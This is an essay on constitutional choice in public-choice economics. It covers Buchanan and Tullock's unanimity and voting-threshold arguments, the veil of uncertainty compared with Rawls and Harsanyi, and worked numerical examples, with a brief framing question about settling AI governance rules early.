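# Constitutional choice under a veil of uncertainty, and whether AI rules must be settled before the leaders are known

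## Choosing rules and choosing under rules

Constitutional choice is the choice of the rules under which a group will later make its decisions. Economists who study it often compare it to setting the rules of a card game. Before the deal, the players have to agree on which cards are wild, how much anyone may bet, and who deals next. Nobody knows what cards will come, so nobody can tell which rules will help them in a particular hand. Each player therefore has a selfish reason to want rules that make a good game for any player.

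Suppose instead that the players pick up their cards before anyone mentions wild cards. A player holding two deuces will argue that deuces should be wild, and a player with a pair of kings will argue that they should not. Each player now knows how the rule would affect their own hand, so they use the discussion of the rules to try to win, even though they are no greedier than before.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of political constitutions on the contrast between choosing rules and choosing under them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their 1962 book, they compared a debate over voting rules to a discussion among people about to play a game, an analogy they credited to the economist Rutledge Vining. Buchanan specified card games ten years later in *Rawls on Justice as Fairness*, where he imagined several people trying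 to sort possible games into fair and unfair ones before playing. They would reject a rule that gave every later round to the winner of the first. They would accept a rule that kept the rounds independent, but they might equally accept one that handicapped the last winner for a few rounds. Buchanan concluded that many different sets of rules would pass and that the players had no obvious way to pick a single best one, which makes the comparison more useful for excluding bad constitutions than for identifying the right one.

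The card-game analogy also has a limit, which *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) points out. Card players all want an interesting game, but citizens need not share any aim. In that respect a constitution is closer to the rules of the road, which let drivers with different destinations and levels of skill use the same streets without colliding.

### Two levels of choice

At the constitutional stage, a group chooses the rules under which it will later make decisions. An in-period choice is a later decision made under those rules. In poker, players choose between stud and draw at the constitutional stage, and deciding whether to fold is an in-period choice. In politics, requiring two-thirds of a legislature to approve any new tax is a constitutional choice, and the vote on next year's tax is an in-period one.

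The line is harder to draw in politics than in cards, because the same decision can be an ordinary choice for the body that makes it and a rule for the people subject to it. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a legislature that forbids landowners to burn brush on their own land. The ban changes the rules for the landowners, but the legislators are making an in-period choice under whatever voting procedure binds them.

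In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) applied the distinction to themselves. They wrote that a preface is the constitution of a jointly written book. Each author would later be tempted to accept praise for the good parts and leave the other with the blame for the mistakes, so they set down in advance who had done what. They gave Tullock the main credit for the model in the sixth chapter and Buchanan the main credit for the emphasis on unanimity. They knew what each had written, but they divided the credit before they knew which parts readers would admire.

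Buchanan and Tullock wrote most of *The Calculus of Consent* in the academic year 1959–60, after Tullock had spent a year on a research fellowship at the University of Virginia, where Buchanan worked. They wanted to work out how a rational individual would want a group to make decisions, and especially how large a share of the group should have to agree. In their answer, the individual weighs the losses he expects from other people's decisions against the effort of reaching agreement. They did not try to draft an ideal constitution, and they said little about courts, vetoes or political parties. The book helped to found public choice, the field that applies the methods of economics to politics. In 1986 Buchanan won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for his work on "the contractual and constitutional bases" of the theory of economic and political decisions.

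### Unanimity as the test of mutual benefit

A group choosing rules needs a way to tell whether a proposal serves all its members or only some. Buchanan and Tullock's test was unanimous consent, which they took from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

In 1896, Wicksell called unanimous and voluntary consent "the only certain and palpable guarantee against injustice in tax distribution" (quoted in Dorn 1987, *Government, the Economy, and the Constitution*). The reasoning starts from ordinary trade. When two people freely swap apples for oranges, an onlooker can infer that both expect to gain, without measuring how much either likes fruit. Similarly, if every taxpayer accepts a public project together with their share of the bill, the onlooker can infer that nobody expects to lose by it.

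Suppose three households are considering a bridge that costs 90 and is worth 100 to one of them and 10 to each of the others. If each must pay 30, the bridge loses by two votes to one, although it is worth 120 in all. If the household that values it most pays 78 and the others pay 6 each, all three gain and vote yes. A second bridge also costs 90, but it is worth 40 to each of two households and nothing to the third. With equal shares it passes by two votes to one, although it is worth only 80 in all, and no division of the bill could win all three votes. Under a unanimity rule, only the first bridge could pass, because only the first can benefit everyone. Buchanan and Tullock credit Wicksell with seeing that many spending proposals, like the first bridge, fail to win a majority when the usual taxes pay for them but might pass quickly if legislators had to look for terms that nearly everyone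 could accept.

But when a decision requires everyone's consent, any one person can withhold it to demand a larger share of the gain. The first bridge produces a net gain of 30, and any of the three households could refuse to sign until it had secured most of that sum. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the costs of such bargaining might approach infinity. A community that required unanimous consent for every decision would decide very little.

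Their solution was to apply the unanimity test to the rules, and to let those rules allow later decisions to be made with less than unanimity. Brennan and Buchanan's example is spending on education. Every member of a community might agree that a legislature should set the amount by majority vote. Those who then dislike the amount have still consented to the procedure, because they expect to do better under it over the years than under one that gives everyone a veto. In his Nobel lecture, which Dorn cites, Buchanan called this move from particular taxes to the constitutional stage the most important contribution of the 1962 book.

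In practice, the test is used more often to judge rules than to describe how anyone adopted them. Brennan and Buchanan ask whether a set of rules *could* have come from a general agreement. Some early reviewers of *The Calculus of Consent* thought its emphasis on unanimity was conservative because it would tend to preserve existing arrangements. The objection has force wherever people start from unequal positions, since someone who benefits from the present rules can veto a change and will be under no pressure to explain why.

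### The veil of uncertainty

Applying the test to rules would achieve much only if people fought less over rules than over decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expected this, because a person choosing a voting rule cannot predict which issues will come up over the next thirty years, let alone whether they will win or lose on each. Such a person can sensibly assume they will sometimes win and sometimes lose, so it is in their own interest to choose the rule that works best for someone with mixed results. People will still disagree, but mostly about how a rule would work in practice, and evidence and argument can narrow these disagreements.

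Brennan and Buchanan argue that people are less certain how a rule will affect them when it is more general and more permanent. They describe a dairy farmer who would strongly oppose a cut in the support price for milk, since he can see that it would make him poorer. The same farmer might support a rule against political interference with any price. That rule would end his milk subsidy, but it would also end the subsidies and controls that raise the price of what he buys, and he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose overall. Permanence also adds uncertainty. A requirement to balance the budget for one year is just a budget decision, and everyone can see who would pay for it, but an indefinite requirement will apply to governments and circumstances that nobody can yet foresee.

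The veil of uncertainty is the name for this condition, in which real people know who they are but cannot predict how a rule will affect them. The idea is older than the phrase. In 1962 Buchanan and Tullock wrote only of an individual who is "uncertain". The image of a veil comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined choosers behind a "veil of ignorance" that keeps them from knowing who they are or will be. The economist John Harsanyi had also pursued this line of thought. In his 1972 review of Rawls, Buchanan did not yet separate the two notions, and wrote of a veil of ignorance "or uncertainty". By 1985 they had separate names. Brennan and Buchanan use "veil of uncertainty" in their second chapter and trace the idea to *The Calculus of Consent*. They preferred their version because it does not require anyone to reason as if they had forgotten their own identity. They also called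 it a partial veil, which becomes equivalent to Rawls's only when people can foresee nothing about their own prospects.

Uncertainty also affects risk-averse people in another way, because they prefer a sure amount to a gamble that pays the same on average, and a less risky gamble to a riskier one with the same average. Buchanan's 1972 review, making a different point, describes two players choosing between a game that pays the winner 60 and the loser 40, and one that pays the winner 80 and the loser 20. If each player has an even chance of winning, both games pay 50 on average, and Buchanan saw no reason to call one fair and the other unfair. A risk-averse player would still choose the first, because an extra 20 matters more to someone who has lost than to someone who has won.

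Brennan and Buchanan give a harsher example, in which a community proposes to pick one member at random and let that person decide who goes to prison and for how long. The procedure is impartial because everybody has the same chance of becoming the dictator. Brennan and Buchanan still expect people to reject it, because the possible losses are so much larger than the expected gains. In a town of a thousand people, each citizen has a one in a thousand chance of holding the power and would otherwise live under it. Even someone indifferent to risk might refuse those terms, so the example is not a clean test of risk aversion. But it does show that people who cannot foresee their own position have reason to pay most attention to the worst that a rule could do to them.

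### Fairer rules and lasting rules

Two claims follow about rules that people choose before they know their positions. They are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that such rules are fairer, which for Brennan and Buchanan means only that people would broadly accept the results wherever they themselves ended up. But in 1972 Buchanan had doubted how far actual constitutions meet this standard. He wrote that people can often foresee their interests far ahead and will act on them, so the rules of real societies reflect a struggle among interests and rarely satisfy any ideal of justice. He did think that institutions could make interests harder to foresee. For example, a group can delay when a rule takes effect or bar officials from enriching themselves in office. On this view, how fair the rules are depends on how much the choosers can predict.

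The other claim is that rules chosen early last longer. Dorn describes people behind the veil as binding themselves for the sake of long-run stability. But people who accept a rule may not keep it, because they decide whether to comply later and with different information. Brennan and Buchanan begin their book with the prisoners' dilemma, in which two parties do better if both keep an agreement than if both break it, but each does best by breaking it when the other complies. Both can agree sincerely and both will still be tempted later, without being irrational or unusually dishonest. A rule's survival also doesn't show that it was a good one. A country may go on driving on the left long after driving on the right would have suited everybody better, because no driver gains by switching alone.

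An early rule is less likely to be fair if people doubt it will last, because the uncertainty that is supposed to make them choose fairly comes partly from expecting the rule to last. A farmer who thinks a rule will lapse after one harvest can work out how it will affect him, and he will support or oppose it accordingly. Card players who expect to renegotiate the rules after seeing their hands have little reason to bargain carefully beforehand.

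Must companies and governments agree on rules for advanced AI before anyone knows who will hold the strongest systems? If so, are they running out of time?

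## Buchanan and Tullock's argument, premise by premise

In Buchanan and Tullock's argument, a person deciding how many members of a group must agree before it can act weighs two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses the person expects from decisions that others make against the person's interest, such as a tax for a road they will never use. Decision-making costs are the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach agreement. Requiring more people to agree lowers external costs and raises decision-making costs, and the best rule for that person is the one with the lowest total of the two.

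### The two costs

External costs are highest when any one member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for its services from a property tax and repairs a street whenever any resident asks. The resident who asks gets most of the benefit and pays a small part of the bill, so people order too many repairs and everyone's taxes rise. Buchanan and Tullock thought the average taxpayer would lose less if one named commissioner controlled the roads than if any resident could order repairs.

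As a rule requires more people to agree, fewer decisions go against any given person. External costs reach zero only when everyone must agree, because nobody consents to their own loss. Buchanan and Tullock's seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, illustrates this with an oil field whose many owners drill into the same pool. Each owner drains oil that the others could have pumped, so they could all gain from a limit on drilling. An owner with unusually modern equipment might support setting quotas by majority vote and then dislike the quotas the majority chose. That owner loses less than before but still loses. Buchanan and Tullock complained that economists had studied the harm private firms do to their neighbours but had said little or nothing about the harm majorities do to minorities, although the victims in both cases can neither prevent the loss nor claim compensation.

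Their eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why the cost of reaching a decision rises so steeply near unanimity. Two people trading apples for coconuts can both gain at a range of prices. Each wants the best price in that range, so each hides how much they want the deal, and they spend time haggling without producing any more fruit. If a third person must also agree, bargaining gets harder, because each is less sure what the others will accept and more reluctant to give way.

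The number of people who must agree matters less than whether each of them can be replaced. In a group of 51 that must be unanimous, any member can hold out for more, but in a group of 100 that needs any 51 votes, a member who asks too much can be replaced by one of the other 49. Some American towns let any 20% of nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning rules. An owner there who refuses compensation risks getting nothing, because too few neighbours might join the protest. If each owner had a veto, the same person could try to claim the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock counted both the hours people spend arguing and the value of deals that fail as costs of decision-making.

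### A worked example

Buchanan and Tullock drew their two curves without numbers, but an invented example shows how they work. The residents of a housing estate need a rule for decisions about shared spending. Let *k* be the share of residents who must agree, and *q* the chance that a particular resident is on the losing side when the residents disagree. Suppose that this resident's external costs, in dollars a year, are 400*q*(1 − *k*)², and their decision-making costs are 20*k*/(1 − *k*). As *k* approaches 1, the external costs fall to zero and the decision-making costs grow without limit.

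If *k* rises slightly, external costs fall at the rate 800*q*(1 − *k*), while decision-making costs rise at the rate 20/(1 − *k*)². The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

(1 − *k*)³ = 10/(400*q*).

For a resident with *q* = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the best rule requires about 54% consent. For a resident with *q* = 1, who expects to lose every time, the right-hand side is 0.025 and the best rule requires about 71%.

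| Share who must agree | Decision-making costs | Total cost if *q* = 0.25 | Total cost if *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $7 | $63 | $232 |
| 50% | $20 | $45 | $120 |
| 54% | $23 | $45 | $108 |
| 71% | $49 | $57 | $83 |
| 80% | $80 | $84 | $96 |
| 90% | $180 | $181 | $184 |

For the first resident, the difference between a 50% rule and a 54% rule is less than a dollar a year. For the second resident, a 50% rule costs $37 more than a 71% rule. Someone with *q* below 0.025 is content to let any one person decide, because their total cost rises as soon as a second person has to agree.

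Residents with the same *q* want the same rule, however selfish they are. Residents who know that they differ will disagree, some arguing for 54% and some for 71%. Suppose instead that nobody knows yet which kind of resident they will be, and that each thinks the two equally likely. Their expected external costs then depend on the average *q*, which is 0.625, so all residents who care only about expected cost will choose about 66%. They agree because they are all minimising the same expected cost, even though none of them has become more generous. For this reason *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that an observer may be unable to tell a purely selfish person from a purely altruistic one at the constitutional stage.

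The best rule also depends on what is being decided. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or basic rights, and to accept less for schools or fire safety. Sometimes a person would prefer that the group not decide at all. If leaving a matter to private action would cost the first resident $60 a year, that resident would gain from giving it to the group only if the rule required about 28% to 72% to agree. The resident would expect to lose too much from other people's decisions under a lower threshold, and meetings would cost too much under a higher one.

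The method assumes that a person can add the two costs together. In a footnote to *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) wrote that it was not clear the two costs belonged on a single scale. In the housing estate example, both are in dollars by assumption. People can put a rough price on an evening spent in a meeting, but pricing the loss of a legal right is harder.

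### When a selfish person would back a partisan rule

The residents agree on 66% only because none of them can tell which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock asked what would have to be true for a selfish person to support a rule designed to favour their own side, and they listed six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The person can predict what kinds of issues will come up.
2. On at least one of these issues, the person can predict the outcome under the rule that works best for people in general.
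3. On at least one of the issues with a predictable outcome, the person would do better under some other rule.
4. A particular alternative rule exists that would give the person better results on the issues where the general rule would hurt them.
5. What the person gains on those issues is more than what they lose on all the others, including the ones they cannot foresee.
6. Everyone else will agree to the alternative.

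For example, the owner of a large fishing fleet is helping to set up a fisheries council. The owner expects the council to vote on catch limits, expects the small-boat owners to pass strict ones by majority, and would like a rule that every measure needs 90% support. The first four conditions hold. But the rule would also make it harder to keep out foreign trawlers or close a polluted bay, and the owner doesn't know how many such votes there will be over the next thirty years. The small-boat owners also will not agree to the rule.

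Buchanan and Tullock accepted that the first four conditions may often hold, so their case depends on the last two. They thought that only a nearly omniscient person could know the fifth was true, and that even someone who could dictate a constitution might therefore choose rules that suited everybody. The sixth fails because they had assumed that everyone must agree at the constitutional stage.

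Both conditions are easier to meet than this suggests. The difficulty of foreseeing the future gives a selfish person reason to prefer a general rule only when many issues matter about equally. If catch limits will decide whether the fleet survives, its owner can ignore almost everything else. The need for general agreement affects whether a partisan rule is adopted, but a selfish person may want one anyway, and the fleet owner can still refuse to sign anything else. If the founding meeting decides by majority instead, the owner may be able to win votes for the rule by promising support on other matters. How much the delegates to real conventions could foresee is a historical question.

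### Lasting coalitions

Buchanan and Tullock wrote that their theory requires people to come to the constitutional stage as "equals" in a special sense. Participants may differ in wealth, religion or occupation, but they must accept the differences without rancour, and the differences must not allow anyone to predict which groups will form permanent coalitions. Buchanan and Tullock thought their analysis had little relevance where one coalition already has a clear advantage and expects to keep it.

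On the housing estate, a resident who belongs to a bloc that wins every vote has a *q* close to zero, and gains almost nothing from a rule that requires outsiders' consent. An outsider's *q* is close to 1. Neither is uncertain, so they have no common sum to minimise. Buchanan and Tullock said that the members of a dominant group would never share power equally for purely economic reasons. They might do so for moral reasons, but the weaker group would rarely believe it. The same problem arises for companies and governments choosing rules for AI if some of them already expect to stay ahead.

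They also warned against overstating this limit. A society can contain rich and poor, or several religions, and still meet the condition, as long as people can move between groups and the winning coalition keeps changing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* considers more deeply divided communities, where people fear what others might do to them and so demand a rule close to unanimity. But people also bargain harder with those they do not know or trust, so reaching decisions under such a rule takes a great deal of time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that these communities should decide fewer things collectively. They suggested that many activities Sweden could sensibly run publicly should stay private in India, Switzerland or the United States.

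This advice does little to help a minority already suffering under a dominant group, since leaving more to private action also leaves existing advantages in place. The concession is also a large one, because a minority most needs constitutional protection where it expects to lose every vote.

### Who chooses the rule for choosing rules?

A group that wants to choose a voting rule needs a rule for making that choice, then another rule for choosing that one, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock saw this problem and put it aside by assuming, "without elaboration", that everyone must agree at the first stage.

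The economists Barbera and Jackson (2000) returned to this problem in *Choosing How to Choose*. They asked which voting rules a group would keep once it had them, leaving aside how the group got its first rule. They call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule can win enough votes to replace it when the group votes under it.

In their model, a group will later choose between making some change and leaving things as they are. Nobody knows yet which they will prefer, but each person knows how likely they are to favour the change. If everyone is equally likely to favour it, they all prefer simple majority rule, even if that likelihood is only 1%. Each person is then more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one, however the votes fall, so they want the larger side to win.

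People who know they differ want different rules. Suppose that four voters each have a 1% chance of favouring the change and six others each have a 99% chance. The four would like the change to need eight votes, and the six would like it to need only four. Four is the smallest number of supporters at which each of the six is more likely than not to be one of them. If exactly three people favour the change, they are almost certainly all from the six, so each of the six has a slightly less than even chance of being among them. If four favour it, the chance is about two in three. Barbera and Jackson show that only thresholds of seven and eight would last in this group. A simple majority of six votes would not, because the six voters who like change would use it to lower the threshold to four.

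Some groups have no stable rule. In one of the paper's examples, three of five voters each have a 1/2 chance of favouring the change, a fourth has a 3/8 chance and a fifth has a 3/16 chance. The first three want a threshold of two votes, the fourth wants three and the fifth wants four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters have enough votes to lower it to two. Once it is two, the other two voters have enough votes to raise it again.

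California had an unstable rule of this kind. State law required approval from two-thirds of voters for certain school taxes and bonds, but a simple majority could change that law. In 2000, 53.4% of voters passed Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55%.

Barbera and Jackson's solution is a separate and higher threshold for changing the rules. In their model, a constitution that uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changes to the voting rule is stable in every group. This lends some support to Buchanan and Tullock, because requiring everyone's consent protects an existing rule, but it does not explain how a group would reach its first agreement. Barbera and Jackson also acknowledge the further question of what rule governs changes to the amendment rule.

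Their model also provides a formal reason for choosing rules early. Once voters know whether they favour the change, a vote on the rule can achieve nothing that a vote on the change would not, because changing the rule takes as many votes as passing the change. Supporters with enough votes to pass the change can also keep the rule that lets them pass it, while supporters with too few cannot lower the threshold.

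### Vetoes and the status quo

The holdout problem returns if everyone must agree to a constitution. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that people can use a veto to demand privileges in return for their consent, as well as to protect themselves. Alexander Hamilton had made a similar point in *The Federalist*. He warned that if the United States wanted to end a war, an ally who wanted to keep fighting could more easily bribe enough people to block peace if approving it took more than a simple majority.

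Buchanan and Tullock could deal with holdouts in ordinary decisions by lowering the voting threshold, but they had no such remedy at the constitutional stage, where they required everyone's consent. Uncertainty may lead people to prefer the same rule, but any of them can still demand something in return for agreeing to it. All the residents of the housing estate may want the 66% rule, and one of them can still refuse to sign until the others agree to repaint his house.

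Being able to leave reduces the danger. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that people who can move to another town don't have to put up with repeated losses or long arguments with stubborn neighbours. Niclas Berggren, in The Independent Review (2014), extends this idea to an imagined country of many jurisdictions, each with its own constitution. Its citizens would have to agree only on a general framework, which requires less uncertainty about their own interests than agreeing on every detail.

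In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) made the broader objection that no rule can guarantee that everyone consents to what happens, because doing nothing is also a policy. If a factory is polluting a river and only a unanimous vote can stop it, the owner can block the vote, and the people downstream must live with an outcome they never accepted. Unanimity can protect people only from changes they oppose, not from existing conditions. In Rae's own example, the rule lets a person with twenty-seven fur coats keep the last one even if selling it would feed a neighbour's sick child.

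Rae disputed an example in the book's *The Rule of Unanimity*, in which a factory's smoke dirties the houses nearby. Buchanan and Tullock reasoned that if the residents lost more from the smoke than the factory would lose by stopping it, the residents could buy the factory and clean it up, provided that bargaining cost nothing. If no such deal was possible, they argued, the harm was "only apparent and not real". Rae called this analytically incorrect. One weakness of the test is that it depends on people's existing wealth, so residents with no savings cannot outbid the factory, however bad the smoke is. It also depends on the factory having the right to pollute until someone pays it to stop, when a law could instead require the factory to pay first.

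Tullock replied the same year in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975). He cited economic research on redistribution that benefits both those who pay for it and those who receive it, and so could win everyone's consent. He added that welfare states mostly move money within the middle class, with relatively little going from rich to poor. If so, dropping the unanimity rule would not by itself ensure that the sick child is fed.

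Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, think that critics treat two complaints as one. The first is that unanimity treats the options unequally, because the existing arrangement needs fewer supporters than any replacement. The second is that it treats people unequally, because supporters of the existing arrangement have more power than its opponents. Any supermajority rule has both features to a lesser degree. If five people vote under a two-thirds rule, for example, two can block a change that the other three want, but two who want a change can't pass it against the other three.

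Munger and Vanberg take the objection seriously, but reply that critics need a method for judging which changes are legitimate without everyone's agreement. Buchanan did not believe anyone had such a method. In a 1975 exchange they quote, he asked "who are you and I to impose our private values" on society. He thought a social scientist who proposes a reform is only guessing until the proposal passes the unanimity test, with the losers actually compensated and not just a showing that the winners could compensate them. Munger and Vanberg also mention that stability is valuable because people who make plans need to know which rules will apply.

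This is a good reply to reformers who would impose their own values, but it does not show that anyone agreed to the existing arrangement. Buchanan recognised part of the difficulty in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of a later book, where he admitted that his account of the social contract so far applied only to a community whose members lived forever. Real people are born under rules that others made. Unanimous agreement to a change is therefore good evidence that everyone expects to gain from their current position, but it does not show whether they should have been in that position.

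### Is a simple majority special?

Buchanan and Tullock saw little special about majority rule. They wrote that requiring 51% of voters to agree did not seem much preferable to requiring 49%, and that anyone who thought otherwise would have to show that one of the two cost curves bent sharply at the halfway point. The formulas for the housing estate produce no such bend.

Rae (1969) found a reason to treat the halfway point as special. He considered a committee member who does not know what proposals will come up, and who may support one that fails or oppose one that passes. He found that simple majority makes these disappointments least frequent. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved the result on the assumption that members do not know their future preferences and vote independently.

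Barbera and Jackson give a short proof that no voting rule satisfies more people on average than majority rule. However the votes divide, siding with the larger group disappoints the fewest people, and majority rule always does this. In a committee of five whose members are equally likely to vote either way, each member gets their way 11/16 of the time under majority rule, or about 69%. This falls to about 63% if four votes are required and about 53% if all five are. A threshold of two votes also gives about 63%, and a threshold of one gives about 53%.

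Buchanan and Tullock anticipated much of this in 1962. In their ninth chapter, *The Structure of the Models*, they grant that simple majority would tend to have the lowest cost if everyone cared equally about the outcome. Suppose that 51 people would each gain $100 from a proposal and 49 would each lose $100. Passing it would produce a net gain of $200, but a 53% rule would block it. If the 49 would each lose $150 instead, a majority vote would still pass it, for a net loss of $2,250. Buchanan and Tullock thought unequal stakes were the normal case. In their tenth chapter, *Simple Majority Voting*, they say that particular minorities often care more about a decision than other people do, and they defend some vote trading as a way for those minorities to make their interests count.

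Rae acknowledged that he had set aside the problem of unequal stakes, and noted that a conservative would probably mind an unwanted change more than the absence of a wanted one. If each opponent of a change loses *w* times as much as each supporter gains, passing it produces a net gain only if the share in favour exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). The best threshold is therefore a half, or simple majority, when *w* is 1, but two-thirds when *w* is 2 and 90% when *w* is 9. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experimental study of voting rules, also treats Rae's result as one for symmetric cases and argues that the threshold should depend on how preferences are distributed.

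The two sides also disagree about compensation. *The Structure of the Models* shows that if the winners can pay the losers at no cost, any voting rule will lead to the same decision. In the example with equal stakes, the 51 gainers could pay the 49 losers a total of $4,900 and still come out ahead, so the proposal would pass even under unanimity. The only drawback of a high threshold is then the effort of bargaining. Rae's committee members cannot pay each other, so a high threshold also blocks good proposals. His theorem is therefore a better guide where payments are impractical, and Buchanan and Tullock's analysis is better where people can strike deals. The book chapter *Constitutional Uncertainties* defends Buchanan and Tullock's starting point and their use of unanimity, but finds less convincing their attack on majority rule and their denial that supermajorities give minorities too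 much power.

Rae also noticed that majority rule gives people a reason to stop voting independently. Three members of his committee of five could agree to vote among themselves first and then all support whatever most of them preferred. Each would get their way 12/16 of the time instead of 11/16. The other two would have no influence and would get their way only when they happened to agree with the three, so their rate would fall from 11/16 to 8/16. If the three expect their arrangement to last, they are the kind of coalition that Buchanan and Tullock excluded from their theory, and they have no selfish reason to support a rule that would give the other two more say.

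## Whether rules chosen without knowing one's position are fairer

Buchanan and Tullock gave selfish people a reason to support general rules. Whether those rules are also fair depends partly on what the people choosing them do not know. John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Buchanan all used uncertainty about the future to derive impartiality from self-interest, but they meant different things by uncertainty and used it to defend different conclusions.

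### Three kinds of uncertainty

In papers published in 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. In a society of ten, the chooser has a one in ten chance of living each person's life, with that person's tastes and income. The chooser knows the exact odds but not whose life they will get. Harsanyi used this condition to justify utilitarianism. He argued that a rational person would pick the society with the highest average utility, or satisfaction, and that such a choice amounts to a moral judgment.

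Rawls also gave the choosers no basis for estimating how likely they were to be rich or poor. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes his thought experiment, they understand how societies work in general but know nothing of their own race, gender, wealth, abilities or temperament, or of anyone else's. Rawls used this condition to justify two principles for a society's basic institutions. Everyone should have equal basic liberties, and inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions open to all and do the most good for the least advantaged. He called this last requirement the difference principle.

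Buchanan's veil of uncertainty applies to real people who know who they are but cannot foresee how a rule will affect them. They are not given the probabilities, and some will guess better than others. Buchanan used this uncertainty to explain why they might all agree on a rule, and he used their agreement to justify whatever rule they chose. *The constitution as a utilitarian contract*, a chapter by the economist Dennis Mueller, therefore describes the theory as both positive and normative, covering how people choose constitutions and how they should. Buchanan thought his approach was closely related to Rawls's. But Georg Vanberg, writing in The Monkey Cage's *Was Nobel Laureate James Buchanan really opposed to democracy?* (2017), calls it open-ended about the political order that results.

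### One choice under each condition

Suppose ten people must choose between two rules. Rule X gives nine of them 100 each and the tenth nothing. Rule Y gives all ten 60.

A person with an equal chance of being any of the ten can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 under Rule X and 60 under Rule Y. Someone who cares only about the average amount will choose X. But Harsanyi's chooser maximises average utility, and going from nothing to 60 may add much more utility than going from 60 to 100. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of 100 is 1, Rule X has an expected utility of 0.9. The chooser therefore prefers Rule Y exactly when the utility of 60 is greater than 0.9.

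Harsanyi's condition favours Rule X for most people and Rule Y for the very cautious. Suppose that utility equals the amount of money raised to a power *a*, where *a* = 1 means indifference to risk and smaller values mean more aversion. The certainty equivalent of Rule X, which is the guaranteed amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble, is then 100 × 0.9^(1/*a*). This is 90 when *a* is 1, 81 when *a* is 1/2, about 66 when *a* is 1/4 and about 59 when *a* is 1/5. The chooser prefers Rule Y only when *a* is below about 0.21. If the figures of 100 and 60 already measured utility rather than money, everyone would prefer Rule X, because utility in Harsanyi's sense already includes the chooser's attitude to risk.

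Rawls's principle compares only the worst positions, which are 0 under Rule X and 60 under Rule Y, so it selects Y. It would do so even if Rule X gave the other nine people a million each. Rawls thought this much caution was reasonable only when people cannot trust any estimate of the odds, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and might otherwise end up in a position they could not accept. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes his conclusion to pessimism and an aversion to risk and to unknown odds. If so, the conclusion depends on the temperament Rawls gave his choosers as well as on their ignorance.

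The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that Rawls's argument supported only insurance against very bad outcomes. People insure their houses because they could not bear to lose everything, but they do not spend all they have to make the worst outcome as good as possible. Someone who wanted insurance would be satisfied with a Rule Z that gave nine people 90 and the tenth 55. Rawls's principle would reject it in favour of Rule Y, which gives the worst-off person 5 more and everyone else 30 less.

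Under Buchanan's approach, agreement by all ten people would justify either X or Y. If they can pay one another, they may find something better than Y for everybody. Rule X produces 900 in total and Rule Y produces 600, so the ten could adopt X and agree that each winner will pay the loser 10, which leaves everyone with 90. An equal split is only one of many that all ten might accept, and Buchanan's test does not rank them.

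### From agreement to fairness

Rawls argues that a rule is fair if people would agree to it without knowing their positions, because the situation in which they agree is fair. *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service*, an article that applies his theory to public health care, explains that this is the idea behind his phrase "justice as fairness". His argument depends on who is in the situation and what each of them brings to it.

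Ten people who do not know which of the ten they will be could still agree on a rule that gives each of them 110 and costs an eleventh person 500. Their uncertainty does not protect the eleventh. The delegates at the Philadelphia convention of 1787 bargained over slavery without consulting anyone who was enslaved. In a similar experiment in *Exclusionary bargaining behavior in 14 countries*, three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, so any two can keep all of it and leave out the third.

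Contractarians, who justify rules by agreement, can reply that everyone who must live under a rule must be included in the agreement. Vanberg attributes this view to Buchanan. This view would disqualify the rule that harms the eleventh person, but it is a moral judgment about membership that has to come before any contract. It also does little for people not yet born, because Buchanan needs people who can actually refuse. Rawls can include them by imagining choosers who do not know which generation they belong to.

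Even among those present, uncertainty gives people a reason to guard only against losses they might suffer themselves. Suppose that seven of the ten know they are safe under Rule X, that each of the other three has a one in three chance of getting nothing, and that all ten are moderately averse to risk, with *a* equal to 1/2. If all ten faced the same chance of getting nothing, each would value X at 81 and choose it. With this knowledge, the seven value X at 100 and still choose it, while the three value it at about 44 and want Rule Y. Harsanyi and Rawls avoid this problem by stipulating that nobody has such knowledge. Buchanan's choosers keep what they know, so he and Tullock had to require that participants come to the constitutional stage as equals. He can reply that a long-lasting rule covers many decisions and that the three may be the safe ones next time. That will not reassure someone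 with an inherited illness who is considering a rule about health insurance, because that person's risk will persist.

Unequal fallback positions disadvantage some people even when everyone is present and has a veto. Suppose the ten people know their places under Rule X and can pay one another. If Rule Y will apply unless they all agree on something else, nobody will accept less than 60. They can adopt X, give each person 60 out of the 900, and bargain over the remaining 300. But if Rule X is already in force, the nine have 100 each and the tenth has nothing to offer them, so no change can win all ten votes. The tenth person gets at least 60 in the first case and nothing in the second, though only the fallback differs.

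An essay in Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* finds a hidden choice of this kind in *The Calculus of Consent*. It reads Buchanan and Tullock as starting from a position in which nobody may act until everyone else declines to object. They could instead have started by letting everyone act as they like until they agree on limits. The starting point determines who must pay whom in a case like Buchanan and Tullock's smoky factory. The agreement cannot justify either starting point, because the bargaining already assumes one.

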